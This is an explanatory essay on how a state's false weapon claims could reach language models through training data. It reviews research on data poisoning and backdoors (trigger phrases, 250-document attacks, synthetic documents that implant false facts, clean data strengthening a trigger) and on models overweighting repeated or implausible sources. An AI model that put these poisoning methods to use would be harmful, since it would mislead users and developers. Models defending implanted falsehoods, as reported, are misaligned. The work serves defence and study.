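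This is the best evidence that planted text matters less than its presence in training data suggests. Commercial models have far more than 1.3 billion weights, so if the trend continues, tuning would remove nearly all of a planted preference. But the experiment doesn't explain the trend, and the trend may not hold for facts. Tuning teaches a model to give balanced answers, which could easily weaken an opinion about car makers but would not supply a different range for the Tarn.

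However, a model's size alone does not determine what tuning removes. In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, the output of a model ten times as large still favoured the Chinese government after tuning. The effect may have lasted partly because the model was exposed to the state text late in training and was tuned mostly in English.

The amounts of planted text also limit the comparison. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so even the lowest dose was roughly 10,000 short passages. The experiment cannot show whether a few hundred pages would be enough to implant a belief.

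### Why the estimate does not carry over to states

A government can publish on its own sites instead of relying on a stranger's comment section, and newspapers repeat what it announces, so the first probability in the formula is close to 1.

The second probability depends on whether a site lets crawlers in. Site owners set rules for crawlers in a file called robots.txt, which most large AI companies' crawlers follow. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared news sites that a rating organisation considers reputable with sites it considers sources of misinformation. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so had been 23 percent in September 2023. The study did not examine government sites separately,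 but a ministry that wants people to believe its figure has no reason to bar crawlers. Future crawls might therefore miss many newspaper articles about the Tarn, including any that question its range, but still collect the ministry's announcement.

Many state media articles also survive filtering, since all those that Li and colleagues collected came from already filtered training sets. This does not give a survival rate, because nobody counted the articles that were removed. Not all filters favour news. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) reports that the filter behind FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb for educational text, reduces the share of general news sites and favours reference works, while DCLM's filter favours question-and-answer sites. An encyclopedia article about the Tarn would probably score higher under FineWeb-Edu's filter than the newspaper report it cites.

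The average survival rate is also a poorer guide to how much of a state's planted text survives than to how many scattered comments do. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) scored about three million pages with ten classifiers and found that differences between sites accounted for 43 to 62 percent of the variation in scores. Pages from the same site therefore tend to pass or fail together. Comments on thousands of unrelated sites will survive at roughly the average rate, but a state news agency may get most of its pages into a training set or hardly any.

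Developers can also exclude such a site by its address. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes an open model for European languages, reports filtering by address in every language and cites European Union and Latvian restrictions on Russian state media. Such filtering removes the original articles but not their copies on other sites, where Waight and colleagues found most of the official Chinese wording.

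Only 28.1 percent of the unfiltered pages that Zhang and colleagues measured were in English. Since the filters discard other languages, the measurements imply that about 31 percent of the English pages passed FineWeb's filters, 54 percent passed C4's and less than 1 percent passed DCLM's. At those rates, a single ministry announcement that led to 300 pages about the Tarn would put roughly 90 pages in FineWeb, 160 in C4 and two in DCLM, if the pages were in English, were typical of the web and all reached the crawler.

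## What planted text does to a model that trains on it

Filtering might leave 90 of the 300 pages about the Tarn in one training set and only two in another. Researchers disagree about how many such pages it takes to change a model. Some experiments suggest that a few hundred documents are enough to change a model of any size, while others suggest that it takes thousands to teach a model a false fact.

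No published experiment appears to have trained a model on a false claim about a weapon. The experiments below used nonsense text, arithmetic, trivia, baking temperatures and Facebook posts about bushfires. None involved military deception or state propaganda, and only the bushfire posts contained a falsehood that people had actually spread.

### 250 documents for a backdoor

The low estimate comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary prose, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish.

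The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016 percent for one with 13 billion. Souly and colleagues argue that the attack's success depends on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the data, possibly because larger models need fewer examples to learn. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

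They found the same pattern with a trigger that made an existing model switch from English to German, and with one that made a tuned model comply with harmful requests. In the second case, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made almost no difference. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the tuning that turns a model into a chatbot.

### Why a false fact is different

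Training text usually contains true statements that contradict a false fact, but it contains nothing that contradicts a backdoor's trigger. Suppose a model reproduced the frequencies in its training text. If *n* passages gave the false answer and *m* gave the true one, the model would assign the false answer a probability of *n*/(*n* + *m*). For a trigger, *m* stays at zero however large the training set becomes, but for a fact such as the capital of France, *m* grows with the training set, so 250 false pages would give the false answer a probability close to zero.

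The Tarn's range is more like the trigger, because denial keeps *m* near zero. If 90 pages with the ministry's false range survive filtering and five analysts publish the correct one, the formula gives the false range a probability of 90/95, or about 95 percent. The figure of 250 documents still doesn't apply to the Tarn, because those documents each used hundreds of random tokens to teach one crude response, while a page about a missile may give its range only once.

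Real models might do better than the formula if training favoured true statements over equally common false ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with arithmetic and algebra. Each of 5,000 problems appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured how much probability the trained model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one the generator could have produced:

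share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrongᵢ))

A model that only matched frequencies would score 0.5. When the errors were random, the largest of the main models, with 86 million weights, scored 0.59, a modest preference for the truth. When one false rule produced all the errors of a given type, the preference disappeared, and even models with up to three billion weights scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

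The model's preference then depended on how often each rule appeared. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs, and when 80 percent did, it preferred the false solution in 90 percent. Consistent falsehoods also survived in ordinary prose when Krestnikov replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in a set of Wikipedia paragraphs. The one exception was a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a problem, which did somewhat worse against the truth. It remains unclear which consistent errors a model can avoid learning.

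A ministry that always gives the same range for a weapon is consistent in this sense, while honest outsiders often disagree with each other. Suppose eight pages repeat the ministry's false figure and eight analysts each publish a different estimate. A model that matched these frequencies would give the ministry's figure a probability of one half and each estimate one sixteenth, so its most likely answer would be the false one. Krestnikov's experiments had a single true answer and sometimes many false ones, but a secret weapon may have a single false figure and many differing honest estimates.

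Competing text also matters when a model has already learned the correct answer. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued the training of Qwen2.5 models on text about 52 well-known facts, such as which animal runs fastest, and varied the share of passages that gave a false answer. With 10 percent false passages, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. With 50 percent, the rate was 27 to 33 percent, and it passed 55 percent only when at least 90 percent of the passages were false. The abstract gives a rate above 55 percent for any share of 50 percent or more, which the paper's results do not support.

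The model's preference often changed suddenly after barely moving for a long period. Partly trained models also generated explanations to support their new answers, such as that helium has four protons. With further training, these explanations broke down into loops and fragments, and scores on a test of common sense fell sharply. The training text contained only passages about the chosen facts, and this unusual narrowness may account for some of the effect.

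### Thousands of documents for a belief

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant false facts in a model as firmly as possible. They had a language model write news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents that took a false claim for granted. Then they trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned, on 40,000 of these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

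They chose 24 claims of varying plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training text ended, so nothing in that text contradicted them. Others were false versions of earlier events, such as a golfer turning down a new league, or technical errors that sound right, such as Roman concrete repairing itself with methane. A few were absurd, including the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

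In tests with different numbers of documents, the false belief typically appeared somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. The absurd claims needed more. The probability the model assigned to a claim before this training was a fairly good predictor of how firmly the training would implant it. An inflated missile range would probably be among the easier claims to implant, because a range of 2,000 kilometres is no less plausible than one of 1,400.

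These numbers don't establish a threshold for the web. Slocum and colleagues tested only 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, so the true threshold could lie anywhere between two of those. Every document promoted the claim, and together they made up half of the text in a short final round of training. Pages about the Tarn would be scattered through trillions of tokens and followed by instruction tuning, which Graf and colleagues found can remove most of a planted preference. On the other hand, almost no true statements would contradict the pages about the Tarn. Repetition can also partly replace volume. For the more plausible claims, training several times on a smaller set of documents worked about as well as training once on a large one.

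In a later study, *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to accept any false fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on documents about many false facts, each preceded by its own tag, and tested it with facts it had never trained on. Their "belief rate" is the share of answers that act on the tagged fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as the source, so it is not a more exact version of the earlier count.

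With 40 training facts, the rate rose from 8 percent for the original model to 21 percent with one document per fact, 28 percent with 100 and 32 percent with 500. (The paper's text attributes the 8 percent to one document, but its table attributes it to the original model.) These figures measure how well a habit of trusting the tag carries over to new facts, not whether one document, or 500, will plant a particular claim in a model's weights.

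The study is more useful for comparing the two ways the Tarn's false range can reach a user, through a retrieved page or through the model's weights. When the original model, Qwen3-8B, went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always mentioned where the fact had come from. Models trained on documents about a fact presented it as their own knowledge. A retrieved page is also text in the prompt, so a user is more likely to learn that a retrieved figure came from a ministry than to learn the origin of a figure in the weights.

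### How deep an implanted belief goes

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model used their implanted false facts the way it used facts learned in ordinary pretraining, or only repeated them when asked directly. One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350. They asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. In most cases the answers fitted the false temperature. Absurd claims were the only ones that often failed to affect the model's answers on related tasks.

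Next they challenged the model by telling it that it had just trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asking it to find the error in a text that contained the claim, and having another model argue against the claim over four turns. Most of the beliefs survived, and the trained model sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Longer reasoning did not help either. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, might note that people commonly recommend 350 degrees and then settle on 450 anyway. If the Tarn's range were implanted this firmly, a user who asked "are you sure?" would learn little from the reply.

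They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. Ordinary probes usually classified the implanted claims as true. Probes designed to catch implanted falsehoods detected most of them, but had the most trouble with the ones that were easiest to believe. These probes missed all the claims about events after the model's training text ended and three of the five about earlier events.

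Whether the documents attributed the false facts to real institutions, invented ones or no one made no clear difference to whether models accepted them. Larger models accepted the claims at least as readily as smaller ones. Although all the documents were in English, models expressed the false belief as often when questioned in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English. The gap between languages that Waight and colleagues found in answers about China may therefore be smaller for a firmly implanted fact. However, Churina and colleagues saw weaker transfer between languages in smaller models, which gave more unclear answers in Russian than in English.

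Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document stating that someone had written it to make language models believe something false. The trained model could recognise such a notice when asked, but the notices did little or nothing to stop it believing the plausible claims. An article that says "according to the ministry" once and then treats a weapon's range as settled may teach the range just as well as one without the attribution. A real fact-check argues against the claim throughout, which could explain why fact-checks improved models' answers in research reported by NPR.

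### From answers to decisions

People also use models to write briefings, compare options and make plans, and a false fact can affect that work without appearing in it. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested how well a model's direct answer about a fact predicts a decision that depends on that fact.

Researchers further trained eight open models on text containing 1,000 false statements for each of several countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Control models trained on the same text with the true capitals. The direct test compared each model's probabilities for the true and false capitals in five differently worded sentences.

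The decision came from a game called Guess the Capital. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model, which does not see the board, answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the country's capital is among four named cities. Every city has its own pattern of seven correct answers, and any two patterns differ in four places. A fixed rule picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers, so the choice can change only if the answers change, and one wrong answer is never enough to change it.

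| Model | False capital preferred in the direct test, after false training | False capital chosen in the game: true → false training | True capital chosen in the game: true → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

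In the direct test, false training appeared to succeed completely, but in the game it raised the choice of the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points across the eight models. The damage was greater than that increase, however, because some answers fitted the true capital and others fitted the false one, and the rule then often selected a third city. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26 points, while its choice of the false capital rose by only 10.

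The direct test could also miss an effect because it records only which capital the model prefers. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which false training moved the choice from the true capital to the false one. Two models trained on true statements differed in this way on only about three boards. In those 15 cases, the false text had almost eliminated the model's preference for the true capital.

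Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair one model by training it on the true capitals. Where the false statements had replaced the true ones, the repaired model preferred the right capital in at least 96 percent of direct comparisons, but it chose the right card only 10.8 percent of the time, slightly below the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. A model that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4 percent after the same extra training. The repaired model chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, which looks more like lost competence than a hidden belief in the false capital. Where the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they more often do on the web, accuracy fell from 88.8 percent before the repair to 82.7 percent after it.

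### The number faded and the story stayed

Tian and Rizoiu also studied a real falsehood, from Australia's bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts reported that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind over the fires, but officers had charged only 24 of them with lighting fires deliberately.

The researchers trained versions of a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from such posts, on corrected versions of the posts, or on neutral text. The passages made up 1.76 percent of the training text. They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. Arson arrests appeared as fact in 15 of 36 answers from the models trained on the false posts, compared with three of 36 after the corrected posts and one of 36 after neutral text. Only seven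 of the 15 gave the figure of 183, and others gave 133, 18 or 13, so searching the answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false ones.

Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages with either the wrong number or the wrong description of the charges, and found that the model could learn either error without the other. When the passages correctly gave the number as 24 but called the charges "arrests for arson", the model made false claims about arrests in 58 percent of its answers. When they gave the number as 183 but described the charges correctly, it made no false claims about arrests but repeated the 183 in 42 percent of its answers.

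The models trained on the false posts also repeated the exact number less often as training went on. Asked how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, they answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies early on and in three of 48 at the end. The researchers compared each reply with two thresholds, 50 and 100, as an official might when deciding whether arson was a major cause. The true figure, 24, is below both. Wrong decisions still rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96, because the models now gave other numbers that were also too high.

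Some of these errors had other causes. Models trained on neutral text, without having seen the posts, made 68 wrong decisions and often answered 133. Models trained on the corrected posts made 48 wrong decisions, and no model gave the right number at the end. The experiment covered one story and one model, with three training runs per condition. The false arrests appeared in two to eight of the 12 answers, depending on the run. The evidence that the story outlasts the number is therefore suggestive, though the separate test of number and wording strengthens it.

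### What direct questions miss

Most of the chatbot audits described earlier gave a model a claim and scored its reply. A similar audit for the Tarn would ask for the missile's range and check the reply for "2,000". A model that no longer gives that number could pass and still write, in a briefing for the neighbour's parliament, that the missile threatens the capital. The official announcement also contains a number and a story, and the government wanted its neighbour to believe the story.

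The same audit could exaggerate the harm. A model might always complete "the Tarn has a range of" with the false figure but seldom use that figure when comparing sites for an air base. Slocum and colleagues found much closer agreement between a model's direct answers and its use of the false fact in other tasks than Tian and Rizoiu did. The variety of the training text may explain the difference. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, training on paraphrases of a single account was enough to change direct answers, but the model used the false fact in other tasks much more often after training on many kinds of document. Guess the Capital used short statements in a few fixed forms, and its false capitals contradicted facts that the models had learned very well.

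If a state announces a false range for a missile, hundreds of pages might copy the claim, while maps, articles on missile defence and speeches about the threat apply it in different ways. The pages that apply the claim may do more than the copies to make a model act on it. An audit should therefore include tasks in which the range matters but the question doesn't mention it, and score the range the model gives separately from the conclusion it reaches.

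Attributing an error to planted text also requires a comparison. Tian and Rizoiu had trained a matching model without the false text. People who audit commercial chatbots have no such model, so an alarming briefing about the Tarn could come from planted text, a general tendency to overstate threats, or a guess.

### Whether clean data helps

How well clean text works as a remedy depends on what it contains. Souly and colleagues found that further training on ordinary text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. Tian and Rizoiu found no such weakening in one test of the false capitals. After further training on text that left out the countries concerned, the number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. This text probably left the false capitals in place because it contained nothing that contradicted them. True statements about the same capitals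 did restore the direct answers.

Clean text can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. Another copy was trained on those lists plus 100,000 similar ones that an uninstructed copy had produced for other users. It answered in German 72 percent of the time when an ordinary question mentioned Michael, and never when the question didn't.

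They explain this with a simple regression. For illustration, suppose the tendency to answer in German is the sum of one weight for the number task and another for the name. In the poisoned lists the two always occur together, so training fixes only their sum, and it tends to assign the effect to the task. A later question that mentions Michael but doesn't involve number lists then produces no German. The clean lists contain the task without the name or any German influence, so they push the task's weight towards zero and leave the name's weight to account for the whole effect.

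Adding ordinary data also strengthened the effect of text that openly displayed the unwanted behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from a user named Michael, each paired with an answer that used obsolete bird names from the 1830s. At most 10 percent of the model's later answers to Michael took on a nineteenth-century manner. When they added 20,000 requests from other users to the training data, paired with answers that used modern names, the rate rose to 72 percent. Developers who test a suspicious batch of text by training a model on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

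The effect depends on a trigger that separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones. The effect disappeared when Clarke and colleagues removed the name from the number lists. Their results therefore do not show that true statements about a weapon would strengthen a false one. But planted claims may come with a natural trigger, such as the language they are written in. If the false range appeared mainly in the language of the Tarn's home country and the true one mainly in English, extra English text might teach a model to keep a separate answer for each language instead of dropping the false one. Nobody appears to have tested this.

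True statements about the disputed fact itself are still the most promising addition. Developers can supply them for the capital of France or for arrests in New South Wales, but not for the Tarn's range. They could instead add text explaining that all 300 pages are based on one announcement. None of these experiments tested whether such text would lower a model's confidence in the number.

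## How to weigh a claim whose source may want to deceive

Even if a developer taught a model that all 300 pages about the Tarn come from one announcement, the model would still have to judge how much weight to give that announcement. Probability theory gives an answer if someone can estimate how often the government would make the same announcement if it were false. Intelligence services have their own methods for this problem, and researchers have begun to measure how language models handle it. The experiments below used fictional tribes, invented public registries and office chat messages, and none involved weapons deception or state propaganda.

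### What one announcement is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its odds form, it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. When a source makes the claim, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability that the source would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the source would make it if it were false.

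Suppose a new weapon has a 0.2 probability of working, judging by how similar projects have fared. The odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Its government wants to deter a neighbour, so it would announce success with probability 0.9 if the weapon worked and 0.6 if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so the announcement raises the odds to 0.375. This is a probability of about 0.27, so the weapon still probably doesn't work.

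Ten newspapers then print the announcement. Someone who mistakes them for ten independent reports multiplies the odds from before the announcement by 1.5 ten times, which gives odds of about 14 and a probability of about 0.94. Once the ministry has made the announcement, the correct ratio for each newspaper is the probability that it prints the story if the weapon works, divided by the probability that it prints it if the weapon doesn't. If all ten newspapers print every announcement, each ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.27. If one of them checks a little, and would print a true story with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.8, the probability rises to about 0.30.

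The result depends heavily on how often the government bluffs. If it would announce a false success with probability 0.1 instead of 0.6, the same announcement would raise the probability that the weapon worked from 0.2 to 0.69. An announcement can also count against the claim, because governments sometimes understate their capabilities. A government that tends to hide working weapons and boast about failed ones might announce success with probability 0.3 if the weapon worked and 0.6 if it didn't. Its announcement should then lower the probability that the weapon worked from 0.2 to 0.11.

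A true statement can still be weak evidence. Iraq would probably have declared in 2002 that it had no banned weapons whether or not it had any, so the declaration alone gave other governments little reason to change their minds.

### What silence is worth

The same rule applies to denial. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that a secret weapons programme exists, and a 0.8 probability that such a programme would leave no public trace. If there is no programme, there is certain to be no trace. The likelihood ratio for finding nothing is 0.8/1, so the odds fall from 0.43 to 0.34, and the probability falls only from 0.3 to about 0.26.

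Finding no evidence of a programme counts more strongly against it when the programme would be hard to hide. If the programme had only a 0.1 chance of leaving no trace, finding nothing would lower the probability that it exists to 0.04. A model that searches the web and finds no evidence therefore needs to estimate how likely the search was to find any if the programme existed. The same applies to a search that finds nobody disputing the Tarn's official range.

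### Evidence that is hard to fake

Evidence is strong when it would be unlikely to exist if the claim were false. Words rarely meet this standard. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), a study of how AI agents respond to pressure from users, points out that anyone can easily claim to be trustworthy, so listeners learn little from such a claim if the speaker's goals may differ from theirs. Physical evidence is usually harder to fake.

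Seismic stations in many countries record underground nuclear explosions. No government controls them all, so it would be very hard for a state to invent a large test or falsify its date. The size of the explosion is less certain, because the signal also depends on the rock and the depth. A state can weaken the signal by setting off the bomb in a large cavity, or imitate a small nuclear test with conventional explosives.

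Investigators can use debris to answer questions that seismic records leave open. In September 1949, an American aircraft collected radioactive particles over the Pacific that revealed an unannounced Soviet atomic bomb test. Missile wreckage can show what fuel the missile burned and how its makers built the tanks.

The value of imagery as evidence depends on who took it. The U-2 photographs of Soviet bomber bases were good evidence because the Soviet Union did not control the camera, although decoys can fool even a hostile photographer. A picture that a government releases of its own weapons is closer to another official statement. In 2008 Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a photograph of four missiles taking off, and at least one of the four had been added digitally.

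Hard evidence may also confirm only part of a claim. North Korea announced in March 2022 that it had launched a new long-range missile, the Hwasong-17. Foreign radars tracked a missile to an altitude of more than 6,000 kilometres, so the flight was real. But South Korea's defence ministry concluded that the missile was probably an older type, the Hwasong-15.

Actions can also be evidence for a claim when they would make little sense or be too expensive if it were false. A government that builds forty launchers and trains crews for them probably has a missile that flies. But states do spend money on deception, as when the US Army fitted the target in its missile defence tests with real explosives. An expensive reaction by the deceived side shows only what that side believes. If the Tarn's neighbour moves an air base out of range, its generals may have trusted the announcement.

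In the example of the new weapon, suppose a foreign radar would record a successful flight with probability 0.7 if the weapon worked and 0.05 if it didn't. That recording would have a likelihood ratio of 14, so it would raise the probability that the weapon works from 0.27 after the announcement to 0.84.

### Separate grades for source and content

Many intelligence services grade reports with the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed in the Second World War and NATO adopted. A letter grades the source's reliability from A to E, based largely on its past record, or is F if nobody can judge it. A number grades the information's credibility from 1 to 5, or is 6 if nobody can judge it. Information gets a 1 only if other sources confirm it, so 300 copies of one announcement of the Tarn's range would not be enough for a 1.

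Psychologists make a similar distinction when they study epistemic vigilance, the ways people avoid being misinformed. *Correction or Manipulation?* explains that people judge whether a speaker is competent and benevolent, and separately whether the message fits what they already know. The Admiralty code combines competence and honesty in a single letter, which is a problem for claims about weapons. The Tarn's own government is best placed to know the missile's range because it has the flight data, but it may not be honest on this one subject. A good record is little protection, since the Joint Chiefs advise deceivers to keep most of their signs truthful. A ministry could earn a B with years of accurate statements about exercises and ship visits, and then give one false range.

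People also use the code less carefully than intended. They mostly assign matching pairs, such as A1 or C3, which suggests that they don't judge source and content separately. Readers of the grades often interpret the same pair differently on different occasions.

### Competing hypotheses

Another method is to compare explanations. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles first written for CIA analysts. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer notes that people tend to pick a favourite explanation and then look for support, although most of the evidence may fit other explanations equally well. In his method, analysts list all the reasonable hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then take one item at a time and judge how well it fits each hypothesis. They can drop items that fit all the hypotheses, since these have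 no diagnostic value.

Heuer uses the example of whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. In a table of invented evidence, he gives no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statement, because Saddam might have said the same thing whether or not he planned to retaliate. Heuer does give weight to more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning an attack.

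Under this method, analysts should not reject the possibility of deception just because they see no sign of it, since a well-planned deception leaves few signs. They should keep it open until they have disproved it, or at least searched for it systematically and found nothing. Heuer also suggests rating how easily someone could conceal or fake each item of evidence, and asking what a foreign deception planner would gain and risk. An analyst could misuse this advice by treating a lack of evidence as proof of a clever deception. That would violate Bayes' rule, because finding no sign of a deception should make it slightly less likely, just as silence lowered the probability of the secret programme from 0.30 to 0.26.

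Heuer allows analysts to fill in the table with probabilities. For the Tarn, with invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Evidence | Probability if the range is 2,000 km | Probability if the range is 1,400 km | Could the ministry fake it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry announces 2,000 km | 0.9 | 0.6 | Easily |
| 300 pages repeat the announcement | 0.95 | 0.95 | No need, since others copy it |
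| The ministry publishes no flight data | 0.9 | 0.9 | Easily |
| A foreign ship tracks a test flight of 1,400 km | 0.2 | 0.7 | Only by flying the missile short of its full range |

Two of the four rows have a ratio of 1, so they don't affect the result. The other two ratios multiply to 1.5 × 0.2/0.7, or about 0.43. If the two ranges seemed equally likely at the start, the official figure now has a probability of about 0.30.

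Most analysts rate how consistent the evidence is with each hypothesis instead of assigning probabilities. They favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which can give a different answer from Bayes' rule. For example, a hypothesis with four items of evidence strongly for it and one against it can lose to a hypothesis with none for it and one mildly against it. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, object that the method also gives no guidance on how to combine new evidence with prior probabilities.

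Researchers tested the method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, half of whom had been randomly assigned to half a day of training in it. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits were in each. The most likely answer by Bayes' rule was the Conda tribe, at 46 percent. Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose it, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts whose answers could be scored.

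The training did change how the analysts worked. Twenty of the trained analysts considered how diagnostic each item was, compared with eight of the untrained analysts. But only three of the trained analysts used the tribes' population shares, compared with 13 of the untrained. The published probabilities imply that ignoring those shares would make the Acanda, who made up 5 percent of the population, look about as likely as the Conda, although the correct probability for the Acanda was only 8 percent. In the example of the new weapon, an analyst who ignored the prior of 0.2 and started from even odds would put the probability after the announcement at 0.60 instead of 0.27.

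The sample was small, and the analysts averaged only 14 months of experience. Only five of the trained group followed the instruction to rely on inconsistent evidence alone, so the experiment tested the training more than the method. The experiment also left out deception, because the captured man had taken a truth serum. Karvetski and Mandel (2023) came closer to testing deception in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, where they varied the reliability of the source and the credibility of the information. People who used the method still did no better than those who used no method. Although the method is popular, Artner, Girven and Bruce report in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that American agencies don't systematically evaluate whether such techniques work.

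The table still shows which evidence matters and which assumptions the conclusion depends on. In his closing chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer tells analysts to ask whether different assumptions would lead to a different conclusion. For a claim about a weapon, the first assumption to vary is how often the government bluffs.

### Which sources models prefer

Language models distinguish between sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's birth date. They measured the probability that each model gave to each answer, first without sources and then with each table attributed to a government agency, a newspaper, a named person or a social media user. The change in probability shows how much the attribution matters, regardless of which answer the model favored without it. The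 people and sources were fictional so that the models could not rely on what they had learned in training.

Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Overall, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it, even though nothing in the tables showed which answer was right.

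Repetition reversed the models' preference for the government. Every model favoured social media users over a government agency when the agency supplied one table and two users supplied identical copies of another. This was mostly because the text was repeated, not because there were more sources. When the researchers printed the users' table once, with both names above it, the models still preferred the government. When they printed one user's table twice, the models favoured the user, although this added no new source. The average shift was about 34 percentage points for two users with a table each, 6 for two users sharing a table, and 30 for one user's table printed twice.

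The models treated a copy as new evidence. Telling them to assess each source's credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers then trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without repeated text. Combining this training with a prompt about credibility removed almost four-fifths of the effect of repetition.

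Schuster and colleagues tested the models without letting them reason step by step, and the largest had 72 billion weights. Larger models that reason before answering might detect that two tables are identical. The 300 pages about the Tarn would be harder for them because the pages are not word-for-word copies.

### Impossible numbers and lone sources

Reasoning does not reliably solve the problem either. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, office chat threads in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. In one thread, an analyst put a company's customer retention at 75 percent while the other three sources averaged 46. The researchers calculated how far a model moved towards the analyst:

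(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

A score of 0 means the model followed the others, and a score of 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure. An estimate of 67 percent would score 21/29, or about 0.72.

The analyst sometimes gave only the number, sometimes described a sound method with valid statistics, and sometimes described the same method with impossible statistics. In the impossible version, the analyst claimed to know the retention rate to within 0.03 percentage points from 2,400 accounts, when a sample of that size gives a margin of error of nearly two points. Irrelevant technical jargon persuaded the models hardly more than the number alone, but the impossible statistics persuaded them almost as much as the valid ones. When the analyst disagreed with all the others, Opus 4.5 scored 0.67 with impossible statistics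 and 0.68 with valid ones, averaged over three subjects.

Opus 4.5 identified the flaw in the retention claim every time it reviewed the claim by itself. In the chat thread, it questioned the figure in only 15 percent of cases, and in 65 percent of those it still endorsed the analyst.

The way the analyst presented the claim mattered most when no other source agreed, and made almost no difference once most of them did. Part of this may come from the score, which is less sensitive when the sources agree, but measurements inside one model, Qwen3 32B, showed the same pattern. A ministry's technical paper that gives an absurdly precise range for the Tarn might therefore have the most influence when every independent estimate contradicts it.

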